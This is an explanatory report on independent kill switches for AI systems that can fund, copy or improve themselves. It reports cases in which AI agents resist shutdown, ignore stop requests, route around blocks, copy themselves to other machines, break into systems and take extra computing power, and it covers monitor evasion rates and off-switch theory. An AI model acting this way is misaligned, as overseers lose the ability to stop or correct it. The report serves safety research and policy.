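# Independent shutdown mechanisms for AI systems that can acquire their own resources

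## What is an independent cutoff, and what is it meant to stop?

A cutoff is any mechanism that stops or slows an AI system from outside. It is independent if it works without the system's cooperation and the operator (the organization or staff running the system) cannot disable it alone. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that refineries and chemical plants already use automatic shutdown systems (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). The idea is newer for AI, and appears as an "AI kill switch" in bills before the US Congress and a California executive order of September 2026. These measures respond to concern about loss of control, a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system.

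A small case from November 2026 shows how such a situation might begin. A software developer left a farewell note from a supposedly dead owner on a virtual Mac for Google's Gemini 4 Neon to find. The note set no task. According to EconoTimes' *Gemini 4 Neon Made Server Copies in Two Tests, Developer Says* (2026), the AI found an empty account, a useless payment card and a server due to shut down in 29 days. It scheduled wake-ups for itself every 30 minutes, duplicated its setup on two servers, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and ran more than 40 sub-agents, some of them working on programming contests with prizes. The first prize money arrived 30 hours after the note. Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền*, a Vietnamese report, puts the wallet's contents at about $5.52.

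By Soha's account, the developer then tried to stop Neon by restricting the Mac's internet connection and blocking the contest site, but Neon sent its traffic through another server and kept working for 13 hours. A Korean report, OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, takes the developer's remark about these measures, "none of it worked", to mean that they succeeded, but the remark fits Soha's version better. In a follow-up trial, the developer emailed shutdown instructions from an unfamiliar address. Neon did not reply, and set itself a rule to reject stop requests from anyone it could not verify. Within an hour of a second email, a usable copy was running on a Linux server. It was ready to take over if the Mac stayed inactive for two hours, but never did.

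This account comes entirely from one developer's posts, and nobody has reproduced the wallet trial. The same developer wrote the software around Neon, which lets an AI schedule its own work and rewrite its own code. According to OhmyNews, the setup also specified that Neon needed nobody's permission. Other leading models did not go as far in the same situation. No one has reported that Neon used its winnings to rent its servers. Alby (2026) describes another agent that did pay for its own infrastructure in bitcoin and also created a "child" bot, but Alby makes Bitcoin payment tools and is not a neutral source.

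Together, these steps form a resource loop, in which an AI system uses its abilities to gain money, computing power or copies of itself, which in turn increase what it can do. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems could soon be able to pay for their own operation. The paper's opening diagram uses sums on Neon's scale. The system earns $5 online, for instance by designing a poster, spends $0.75 on running costs, and then creates a new copy of itself in the cloud.

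### What there is to switch off

An AI model is a computer program, usually produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI agent can plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human oversight. Both definitions follow *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped to shape. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running a model is called "inference", and an agent needs more of it for every step it takes. Inference is done on AI chips, which are processors built to do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. A data center is a building that houses thousands of these chips, along with the power, cooling and network connections they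 need.

These distinctions matter because "copying itself" can mean two different things. Neon's backup held memory, passwords and access keys, including one for the model's provider. The weights presumably never left Google's machines, so the copy had to request inference from Google. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told several models to break into other computers on a controlled network and copy themselves there. Some moved both their weights and their "harness", the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. The computers had deliberately planted flaws, and Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert outside the study, thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network at every hop would attract notice. Still, the provider can stop a copy like Neon's by closing the account it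 uses, whereas a copy with its own weights runs until somebody finds the machine.

The cutoff itself can use learned or designed components. A learned component gets its behavior from training on data, while a designed component does what an engineer specified. For example, a fuse melts above a certain current, and a door lock compares a code with a stored one. Designed components can be faulty too, but an engineer can usually say in advance what should trigger them and test for it. Nobody has a full list of the cases a learned component will get wrong.

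### Four parts and three tests

Any cutoff has four parts. A sensor detects a condition, decision logic determines whether it calls for a stop, an actuator carries out the stop, and an authority may order or veto it. Each part can be a learned system, a designed system, or a person, and each can be inside or outside the operator's reach.

One example is the emergency procedure that OpenAI overhauled after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes it, the sensor is another AI that reads the agents' chain of thought, the running text in which a model works through a problem, and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The logic is a rule that human responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm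 within 30 minutes. The actuator is whatever controls OpenAI uses to pause its agents, and the authority is OpenAI.

The issue in the follow-up trial with Neon was who had the authority to order a shutdown. A careful employee would also ignore a stranger's email that says "shut down and delete your work." But Neon decided whose orders counted, so the system that was supposed to be stopped could in effect veto its own shutdown.

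An agent usually works on its operator's machines with its operator's passwords, so a part within the operator's reach tends to be within the agent's reach too. The overlap is not complete. A power breaker in a locked basement may be beyond any software, yet the owner of the building can walk downstairs and bypass it. That leaves three separate questions to ask of any proposed cutoff:

1. The alteration test: does the cutoff run on anything the AI system can alter?
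2. The judgment test: does it depend on a learned judgment?
3. The operator test: can the operator alone disable it?

A cutoff is independent if the answer to both the alteration test and the operator test is no. The judgment test is a further, contested requirement, since a cutoff that no one can interfere with could still be triggered by a trained monitor.

OpenAI's procedure relies on a learned sensor, and OpenAI could turn the whole procedure off. It is less clear whether the agents could alter it, because they write the text that the monitor reads even if they cannot touch the monitor itself. The procedure still has some value, since OpenAI says the current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But such a sensor can miss attacks. Axios also covers Anthropic's monitoring, as described in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded.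 Of 40 simulated attacks, 20 evaded the monitors in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight in every trial.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. When a person at the customer company gives the order, the product blocks the credentials the agent needs. This need not involve any learned judgment, and MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product fails the operator test because the operator decides whether to use it. A stop written into the software around Neon would have failed the alteration test as well, because Neon repaired that software and released a revised version within five hours.

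The design that comes closest to passing all three tests is an AI chip that computes only while it holds a valid license, a signed message that expires. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a version in 2024. Checking a signature takes no learned judgment, and the authorizer, the party that issues licenses, need not be the operator. According to Axios, the think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around it, and that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate. Somebody also has to decide when to withhold a license, and if that decision rests on an AI monitor's alarm, the cutoff still depends on learned judgment.

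### Where a cutoff can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort cutoffs by the layer of technology at which they intervene, and stress that each layer allows both surgical and blunt action. Five levels cover most of what people have proposed:

| Level | Narrow use | Broad use | Who would usually hold the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Withhold licenses from every chip of a type | Data center operator or authorizer |
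| Facility | Cut power to one rack of machines | Cut power to the whole data center | Data center operator or electric utility |
| Network | Block one internet address | Sever connections among many addresses | Network provider |
| Cloud account | Suspend one rented server | Freeze a company's entire account | Cloud company |
| Model service | Revoke one customer's access key | Withdraw the model from all customers | Model provider |

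The party with technical control, which Feldgoise and colleagues call the intervention owner, need not be the developer or owner of the technology. This matters for the operator test because a company that rents its computing cannot stop its cloud provider from cutting it off. A company that owns its data center is much better able to prevent a cutoff.

Broad use is more disruptive, because everyone else on the same chips or network loses service too. Some measures don't stop a system completely. Throttling, for example, slows it by reducing the hardware resources available to it. Limits on interconnects, the links between chips, can serve this purpose, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists them among possible data center controls.

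The right level for a cutoff depends on what has gone wrong. For a criminal using a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest narrow measures such as blocking an internet address or restricting access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader cutoffs at once, each with a different owner who has to be found and persuaded. Neon would have been comparatively easy to cut off. Google could have revoked its access to the model, but Neon also had ten days left on a subscription to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and another model watching over it, so revoking that access might not have been enough. A billing problem at Google Cloud once knocked out some of Neon's backup services, in effect an unintended cutoff at the account level.

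Account-level measures require an account, and some sellers no longer ask for one. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes Conway Cloud, a marketplace where software can rent servers and inference with digital currency, without registration or identity checks. Its companion, an agent template called Automaton, runs only as long as its wallet holds money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) discusses agents that keep their cryptographic keys in a sealed area of a processor. Even the person who deployed such an agent cannot extract the keys or sign in its place, so that person's cooperation is no longer enough to shut it down. Most of the paper is fiction set in 2035, but its example, Spore.fun, is real. Launched in 2024, it runs language-model agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and breed successors.

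These systems still run on physical machines. Qu and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they can replicate. An agent tied to one host stops when that host stops, however much money it has. If an agent can start new copies faster than people can find and stop the running ones (the takedown rate), shutting down any single copy achieves little.

### The dispute

Supporters of independent cutoffs argue that a system able to pay for its own computing could outlast any safeguard that depends on its training or its operator's goodwill, so at least one safeguard should depend on neither. Skeptics argue that a trigger simple enough to need no learned judgment will fail to distinguish dangerous activity from ordinary heavy use, and that giving someone other than the operator control of the switch creates a new danger.

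The first view has support inside the industry. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware and an early engineer on Google's AI chips, argued in a September 2025 keynote, *Agents, Architecture, and Alignment*, that safety "has to be built into the hardware". The argument, as reported in The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, starts from agents that work for days while the user is away. Ho said that most safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure, that it will do the right thing and that "you can pull the plug". Ho called models "really devious" and said a hardware engineer ought to make sure the plug can be pulled, but did not claim that pulling it was impossible. The proposals included real-time cutoffs in the orchestration fabric that coordinates a cluster's machines, sensors in the silicon that detect unusual patterns of computation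 and memory use, and protected areas on the chip to enforce safety policies.

Ho's proposals mainly address the alteration test, and only partly, because an orchestration layer is largely software. Whether they pass the judgment test depends on how the sensors tell unusual from usual. They don't address the operator test, since a company that builds such features into its own clusters would presumably hold the switch. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further on this point. It objects that AI has no emergency off-button like those on factory equipment, and calls for governments to hold one too.

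Many doubters accept the argument until that last idea. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, a response to an earlier proposal for remote shutdown through chips, warned that such a switch would be an attractive target for hackers and could let repressive governments shut down projects. Doubters can also point out how much an agent like Neon still depended on ordinary services, any of which could have refused it. But Neon kept going for 13 hours, which suggests that these refusals would have to be faster and better coordinated than a single developer could manage. This is an argument for better cutoffs of some kind, though not yet for ones that operators cannot disable.

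## How can an AI system's abilities increase its own resources?

An AI system could use its abilities to gain the means to do more through three feedback loops. It could earn money and spend it on computing power, start copies of itself that also earn money, or improve itself by rewriting the software around the model or helping to train a better model. These loops require different abilities, so progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the others.

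Qu and colleagues combine all three in their model of a "self-sovereign agent", a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources for its own operation without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels on the way there:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Browse, run code and use online services, on accounts and computing power that a human sponsor supplies | End the process or revoke its credentials |
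| 2. Self-funding | Control money and earn at least its running costs | Shut down the machine or account that hosts it |
| 3. Replicating | Set up copies on other machines and pass on its keys, memory and instructions | Stop copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | The same as level 3, against tactics that keep changing |

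Switching off one machine is no longer enough from level 3 onward. But real agents do not necessarily reach the levels in order. Neon duplicated its setup on two servers and revised its own software, which are level 3 and level 4 abilities, while it still depended on its developer's access keys.

### Earning enough to keep running

An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even. Qu and colleagues write the condition as:

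E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C_op is its operating cost over the same period. C_inf covers inference, C_tool covers outside tools and services, C_cloud covers rented servers and storage, C_tx covers cryptocurrency transaction fees, and C_retry covers failed attempts. A failure adds to C_retry and may also mean that a client doesn't pay.

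The paper cites one developer's agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites the AI company MiniMax's figure of roughly a dollar an hour to run its M2.5 model in some configurations. Running an agent nonstop at that price would cost $168 a week, which would leave about $32 of the $200 for other expenses. But the two figures come from different systems, and the blogging agent might not keep earning that much.

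Freelance work offers better evidence. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, a test built from jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. It includes 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work and more than $140,000 in fees, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

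When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed only 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next best were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues had used the 2.5% figure as evidence that self-funding agents were still some way off, but that figure is now badly out of date.

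The test does not measure profit, but its prices allow a rough estimate. The median job paid $200. The average was about $583, because some jobs paid far more. If clients pay only for work that passes, and success does not depend on the price of the job, the expected revenue per attempt is:

| Model | Success rate | Job at the median price | Job at the average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $32 | $92 |
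| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | $83 | $241 |

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and cheaper models up to $50. An agent that spent the full $150 each time would have lost money in July at either the median or the average job price. At the November success rate, it would still lose money at the median price but would profit at the average price, if Fable 5.2 costs no more to run. The assumption about price has some support, since success rates in July did not fall on projects that had taken the human longer. Most projects did not reach the $150 limit, so actual costs were probably lower.

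Other omissions make the estimate too generous. Each agent received a brief and the files, and did not have to find a client or outbid anyone. Welingelichte Kringen notes that the test also omits conversations with clients and assignments that run for months. Agents also judge their own work poorly. The Center for AI Safety had to add a second agent to criticize the first one's drafts, and an automated judge that the center built passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its actual 3D model, which was malformed, and a freelancer who did that regularly would soon lose clients.

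Tests on office work find a similar gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the Remote Labor Index and similar tests use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so even high scores would not imply the automation of a whole profession.

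But an agent that only has to cover its server bill needs to be profitable in just one narrow line of work, or just some of the time, as Qu and colleagues argue. By that standard, the November results make breaking even plausible. It is still unproven whether an agent could find such work by itself and keep earning for months, which is difficult because small errors build up over long tasks.

The agent also needs a way to receive and spend money. Traditional banks require a customer with a legal identity, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can open a cryptocurrency account and transfer funds without registration or identification. Sellers such as Conway Cloud already accept cryptocurrency. The survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers, though it judges that AI and crypto are still in the very early stages of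 meaningful integration. Most existing agents with their own wallets, including those on Spore.fun, rely on a single source of income, typically the sale of novelty tokens. According to Qu and colleagues, this makes them vulnerable when a platform changes its rules.

An agent that ran on a hijacked computer would cut C_inf and C_cloud to almost nothing, and might break even with hardly any revenue. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent aiming for steady revenue could drift into spam or phishing if these paid better than legal work, even if its developer never intended it.

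### Copying faster than people can shut down

Qu and colleagues write the condition for level 3 as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online and λ_takedown is the takedown rate. If both rates are constant and apply to each copy, the expected number of copies after t days is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of an AI system starts 0.5 new copies per day on average, and people stop copies at a rate of 0.3 per copy per day. The population then grows at a net rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every 3.5 days, so one copy becomes about 400 in 30 days. If people stop copies at a rate of 0.6 instead, the net rate is −0.1 and the population halves about every seven days. A population of 400 copies would then shrink to about 20 in a month, and eventually to none.

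The figure of 400 is an average, and actual outcomes vary widely by chance. At the first pair of rates, a family, meaning a single copy and all its descendants, has a 60% chance of dying out (0.3 divided by 0.5), because somebody may stop the first few copies before they multiply. The families that survive have about 1,000 copies on average by day 30. If ten copies start out, the chance that all their families die out falls to about 0.6%. Early takedowns are therefore far more effective than late ones, which is one reason the speed of a cutoff matters.

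Real rates would not stay constant. Growth would slow because copies looking for the same kind of work compete with one another, so each earns less as their number grows. Each copy also has to cover its own running costs while saving enough to launch another, which slows growth further. But investigators have limited time. If they could stop at most 30 copies a day, the population would keep growing once it passed 60, since 60 copies produce 30 new ones a day.

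A measure that stops many copies at once can avoid this race. Copies that all request inference from one company stop working when that company refuses their requests. A shared source of money can also be a weak point. Qu and colleagues describe copies that share a wallet with the developer, who can halt them all by withdrawing the funds. Nobody can do this if each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues expect shared or partly shared wallets to come first because developers want the profits. Copies with their own weights and money, spread over many sites, would be much harder to stop together.

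Some AI systems can already copy themselves in prepared settings. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves to a device they had access to, without telling them how. An attempt succeeded if it produced a separate, running copy with the same functions. Each system had ten trials, and eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, or weights. The researchers mainly chose models with published weights, which a system can copy in full.

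These systems had permission to use the second device. The models in Palisade Research's break-in experiment did not. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the success rates for the open-weight models. The larger of two Qwen models refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. In the other 47, it gained full control of the target computer 64% of the time but produced a working copy in only nine runs (19%). The smaller model gained full control in 36% of 25 runs and never produced a working copy. The larger model ran on two Nvidia H100s, which are expensive data center chips. An escaped copy of that size would need comparable hardware, which most office computers lack.

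In both experiments, the researchers told the systems to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without that instruction. The agents ran as a service on a computer cluster and were told to keep the service available while an automated process kept removing running instances of it. The lasting solution was to set up a separate deployment that the process would not touch. Of 21 model variants, 14 never did this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most often, in 70% of runs. Others kept adding instances to the deployment that the process was cutting back.

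Several models also started more instances than the job required. Claude Sonnet 4 went beyond three instances in 90% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, which Liu and colleagues count as overuse. This is a modest case of agents taking extra computing power, since they already had the right to start new instances in the cluster. Still, it suggests that an agent can expand without any desire to grow, because more copies look like a way to finish its task. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be more capable, more restrained or both.

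None of these three experiments measured copying while people were actively hunting for the copies, and none required a copy to cover its own costs. They therefore show that λ_spawn can be above zero, but not that it would exceed the rate at which a serious takedown effort removes copies.

### Improving the system itself

An agent can improve itself using few resources by changing the tools, memory and instructions in its harness. Qu and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent observes its results, proposes a change, tests it, installs it, and reverses it if performance drops. Neon's repairs to its own software were of this kind. Such changes can also break things that used to work, and Qu and colleagues consider reliable self-modification an unsolved problem.

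Training a better frontier model takes far more chips than an agent could rent with freelance income, so for now this loop runs mainly inside AI companies, which supply the chips and decide what to do with the results. The jump on the Remote Labor Index between July and November came from new models that Anthropic built and released, not from agents reinvesting their earnings.

AI does a growing share of the work behind such models. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says that AI can now automate a major part of AI research and development. It cites the evaluation group METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that an AI can complete half the time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. This trend does not apply directly to the earning loop, however,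 because the Center for AI Safety found on the Remote Labor Index that the time a job took a human was a poor predictor of whether an AI could do it.

Open-ended research has proved harder for AI agents than engineering. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but they are consistent with AI speeding up human researchers without replacing them.

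There is no single point at which AI research becomes automated. Epoch AI divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Google instead sets thresholds for accelerating and for automating AI research, and FutureSearch (2026) reports that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists them as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will announce by late 2027 that a threshold has been crossed. For now, people are still involved in the research and could interrupt it, but they work for companies with strong reasons to keep it going.

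### Reasons an AI system might hold back

An AI system with these abilities might not use them. Two academics argue that a capable system might decline to improve itself, because a more powerful successor would threaten it much as powerful AI threatens people.

The older argument is an economic model. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a world in which the strong can take everything that weaker agents hold. A person of strength s has resources f(s), and it costs an AI c(y) to reach strength y. The AI therefore chooses y to make the following as large as possible:

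∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral adds up everything the AI can take from people weaker than itself. If each increase in strength brings in more than it costs (f(s) > c′(s) at every s), the AI keeps getting stronger until it holds everything. It must also be able to pay for each increase with what it has already taken, so the first increase has to be free. This is a mathematical model of a resource loop in which the AI seizes resources, whereas in Qu and colleagues' model it earns them.

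Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. Suppose the first AI's goal is to make paperclips. A specialist in gaining power would be stronger than its creator and would take the resources for some other use, so paperclip production would stop. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It would still use research AIs, since they cannot seize anything and it can withhold resources from them.

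The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Gans acknowledges that if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goals, the runaway outcome returns. Agents like Neon already change their own harnesses without creating a separate specialist. The earning loop also remains possible in the model, because self-restrained AIs still acquire resources through voluntary trade. Gans says this trade cannot leave people worse off, but Qu and colleagues expect that self-funding agents could push down freelancers' wages.

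Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, avoids both assumptions and considers the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk from a successor with different goals, and aligning a successor, which means ensuring that it pursues its creator's goals. An AI that could improve itself would do so if it did not recognize the risk, but would wait if it recognized the risk and could not yet align a successor.

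Salib thinks AI systems will be able to recognize the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and will learn to align the improved systems last, because each harder problem seems to include the easier one. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue different ones, which is enough to recognize the danger. It must also be an expert in machine learning. Aligning a capable successor is harder still, since most ways of building a capable AI would presumably produce one with the wrong goals. Humans fit this pattern, since most can understand the risk, few can advance the technology, and none has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it.

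Copying may not avoid the problem. An exact copy has the same goals, but if the original's goal is to maximize its own output, the copy will try to maximize its own output instead and compete with the original for resources. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for its own actions. A shared wallet could reduce the competition by crediting every copy's earnings to the same total. This works only if the copies aim to increase that total, and an AI's learned goals may differ from those its developer intended.

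The argument assumes an AI with lasting goals of its own that it acts to protect, and many systems may not fit that description. The agents in Qu and colleagues' model pursue objectives that a developer sets, so a developer who wants copies can ask for them. The Fudan systems copied themselves when asked. Salib also excludes two cases that resemble current practice at AI companies: people improving AI with tools that are unaware of their own goals, and people running millions of human-level AIs that coordinate freely. Humans still direct most AI research, so continued progress does not refute the predicted plateau, and an AI's reluctance may make little difference.

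An AI's reluctance to improve itself would do even less to restrain the earning loop. Salib considers running the same AI on faster hardware a limited, lower-risk form of improvement, partly because the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. But an agent that rents servers needs only money and a willing seller, and it can keep its model unchanged.

An AI that held back for these reasons would not necessarily be easier to control. Salib suggests that such systems might sabotage human research to prevent stronger rivals from emerging. An AI that is wary of a successor because it wants to protect its goals also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

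## Could the system be trained to accept being switched off?

Any goal that an AI system can't pursue once it stops running gives it a reason to keep people from using its off switch, even if it places no value on its own existence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The more the system could still achieve, the stronger that reason is. An agent that expects to earn $200 next week loses $200 by stopping today, along with whatever it could have done with the money.

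Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this argument proves as much as its supporters need it to. An AI system may have many goals at once, and a goal such as respecting people's wishes could outweigh the advantage of staying on. A catastrophe would also set back most goals, so a system whose actions were leading to one might have good reason to stop. The system would still have an incentive to stay on, but the strength of that incentive depends on its other goals, which developers can influence through training.

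### Doubt about what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that wants whatever a certain person wants, but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can bypass the off switch and act at once. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing its plan and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

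Suppose the robot believes the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring yields +10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

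Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7, and deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.9. The advantage is only 0.2, and human error can easily wipe it out. If p is the probability that the action is good, and e is the chance that the human makes the wrong choice in either case, deferring is worth:

10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

At p = 0.99 this equals 9.9 − 10.1e, which is more than 9.7 only if the human errs in less than about 2% of cases.

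| | Robot is 60% sure | Robot is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a human who errs in 10% of cases | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Error rate above which the robot stops deferring | 43% | 2% |

If the human is unreliable enough, the less confident robot switches itself off, which is safe, but the confident one bypasses the switch. The 99% is the robot's own estimate. If the true probability is 60%, the robot still bypasses the switch, even though the action is worth −2 on average. An overconfident system has the weakest incentive to defer, though people most need to be able to stop that kind of system.

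It is sometimes right for an AI system to bypass human control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that a capable AI system might come to see its operators the same way.

Later work relaxed some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, which gives the AI new reasons to disable the switch. The AI always defers to a human who is better informed than it is, and never to one who is less informed. An agent that has run a business for months through dozens of accounts may well know more about that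 business than the person who controls the switch.

All of this assumes that the system aims to serve the person. Nobody knows how to guarantee that through training, so the game describes a worthwhile goal more than a method for reaching it.

### Learning as if nobody had interfered

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford worked on a narrower problem in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and comes to favor those that bring reward. If people often stop the system before it gets a reward, it may learn to avoid interruptions. A system that does not learn to avoid them is called a safely interruptible agent.

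Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on its learning method. For example, a cleaning robot might get 10 points for cleaning the kitchen and 7 for the bedroom, while a person stops it on half of its trips to the kitchen. With a method called Sarsa, the robot values each step by what it actually does next, so its estimate for the kitchen falls to about 5 and it learns to clean the bedroom instead. With Q-learning, it values each step by the best thing it could do next, so the kitchen keeps its value of 10 and the robot keeps going there. According to *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can easily be made so.

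The guarantee covers only what a system learns from past interruptions. A language model trained on text about off switches could work out that a shutdown would end its task, even if nobody had ever stopped it.

### Cooperation and indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets a broader goal. It defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. Thorstad lists the paper's four requirements. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The last requirement matters especially for agents that copy or rewrite themselves, because a new version might not accept shutdown even if the old one did.

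One method, utility indifference, compensates the system for shutdown. If staying on is worth 9.7 points to it and stopping is worth 0, the designer adds 9.7 points whenever someone presses the button. The system then gains nothing by preventing a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If repairing a broken button would lower the system's score by 0.1 points, the system will leave it broken. If the designer sets the compensation slightly too high, the system has a reason to get the button pressed. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the corrigibility work, said that no proposal had met all the requirements and called the problem "wide-open".

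### Indifference to running longer

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved three theorems that help explain the difficulty. The first shows that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. The second suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. According to the third, an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will make larger ones. An agent that reinvests its earnings in more computing power is patient in this sense.

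Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the effect of a request. A dog may prefer to eat what it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about people has a new reason to stop. Thornley thinks it would be hard to confirm that training had made the system's aversion to tampering general and strong enough. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned system might still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This answer is more convincing for an emergency than for a routine stop, when the system has no evidence that continuing would do harm.

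Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather earn $11 than $10 in two hours, but has no preference between a two-hour run and a one-hour run. Suppose it can earn $1 in its first hour and $10 in its second, with a 50% chance that someone switches it off in between. It could reduce that chance to 10% by blocking the shutdown button, but it would then earn nothing in the first hour.

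An ordinary agent that maximizes expected earnings blocks the button, because it expects 0.9 × $10 = $9 from blocking it and $1 + 0.5 × $10 = $6 from leaving it alone. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each possible length of the run. Leaving the button alone earns $1 more than blocking it whether the run lasts one hour ($1 instead of nothing) or two ($11 instead of $10), so the agent leaves it alone. This reasoning holds only if blocking the button uses up resources such as time, energy or computing power, which Thornley considers likely.

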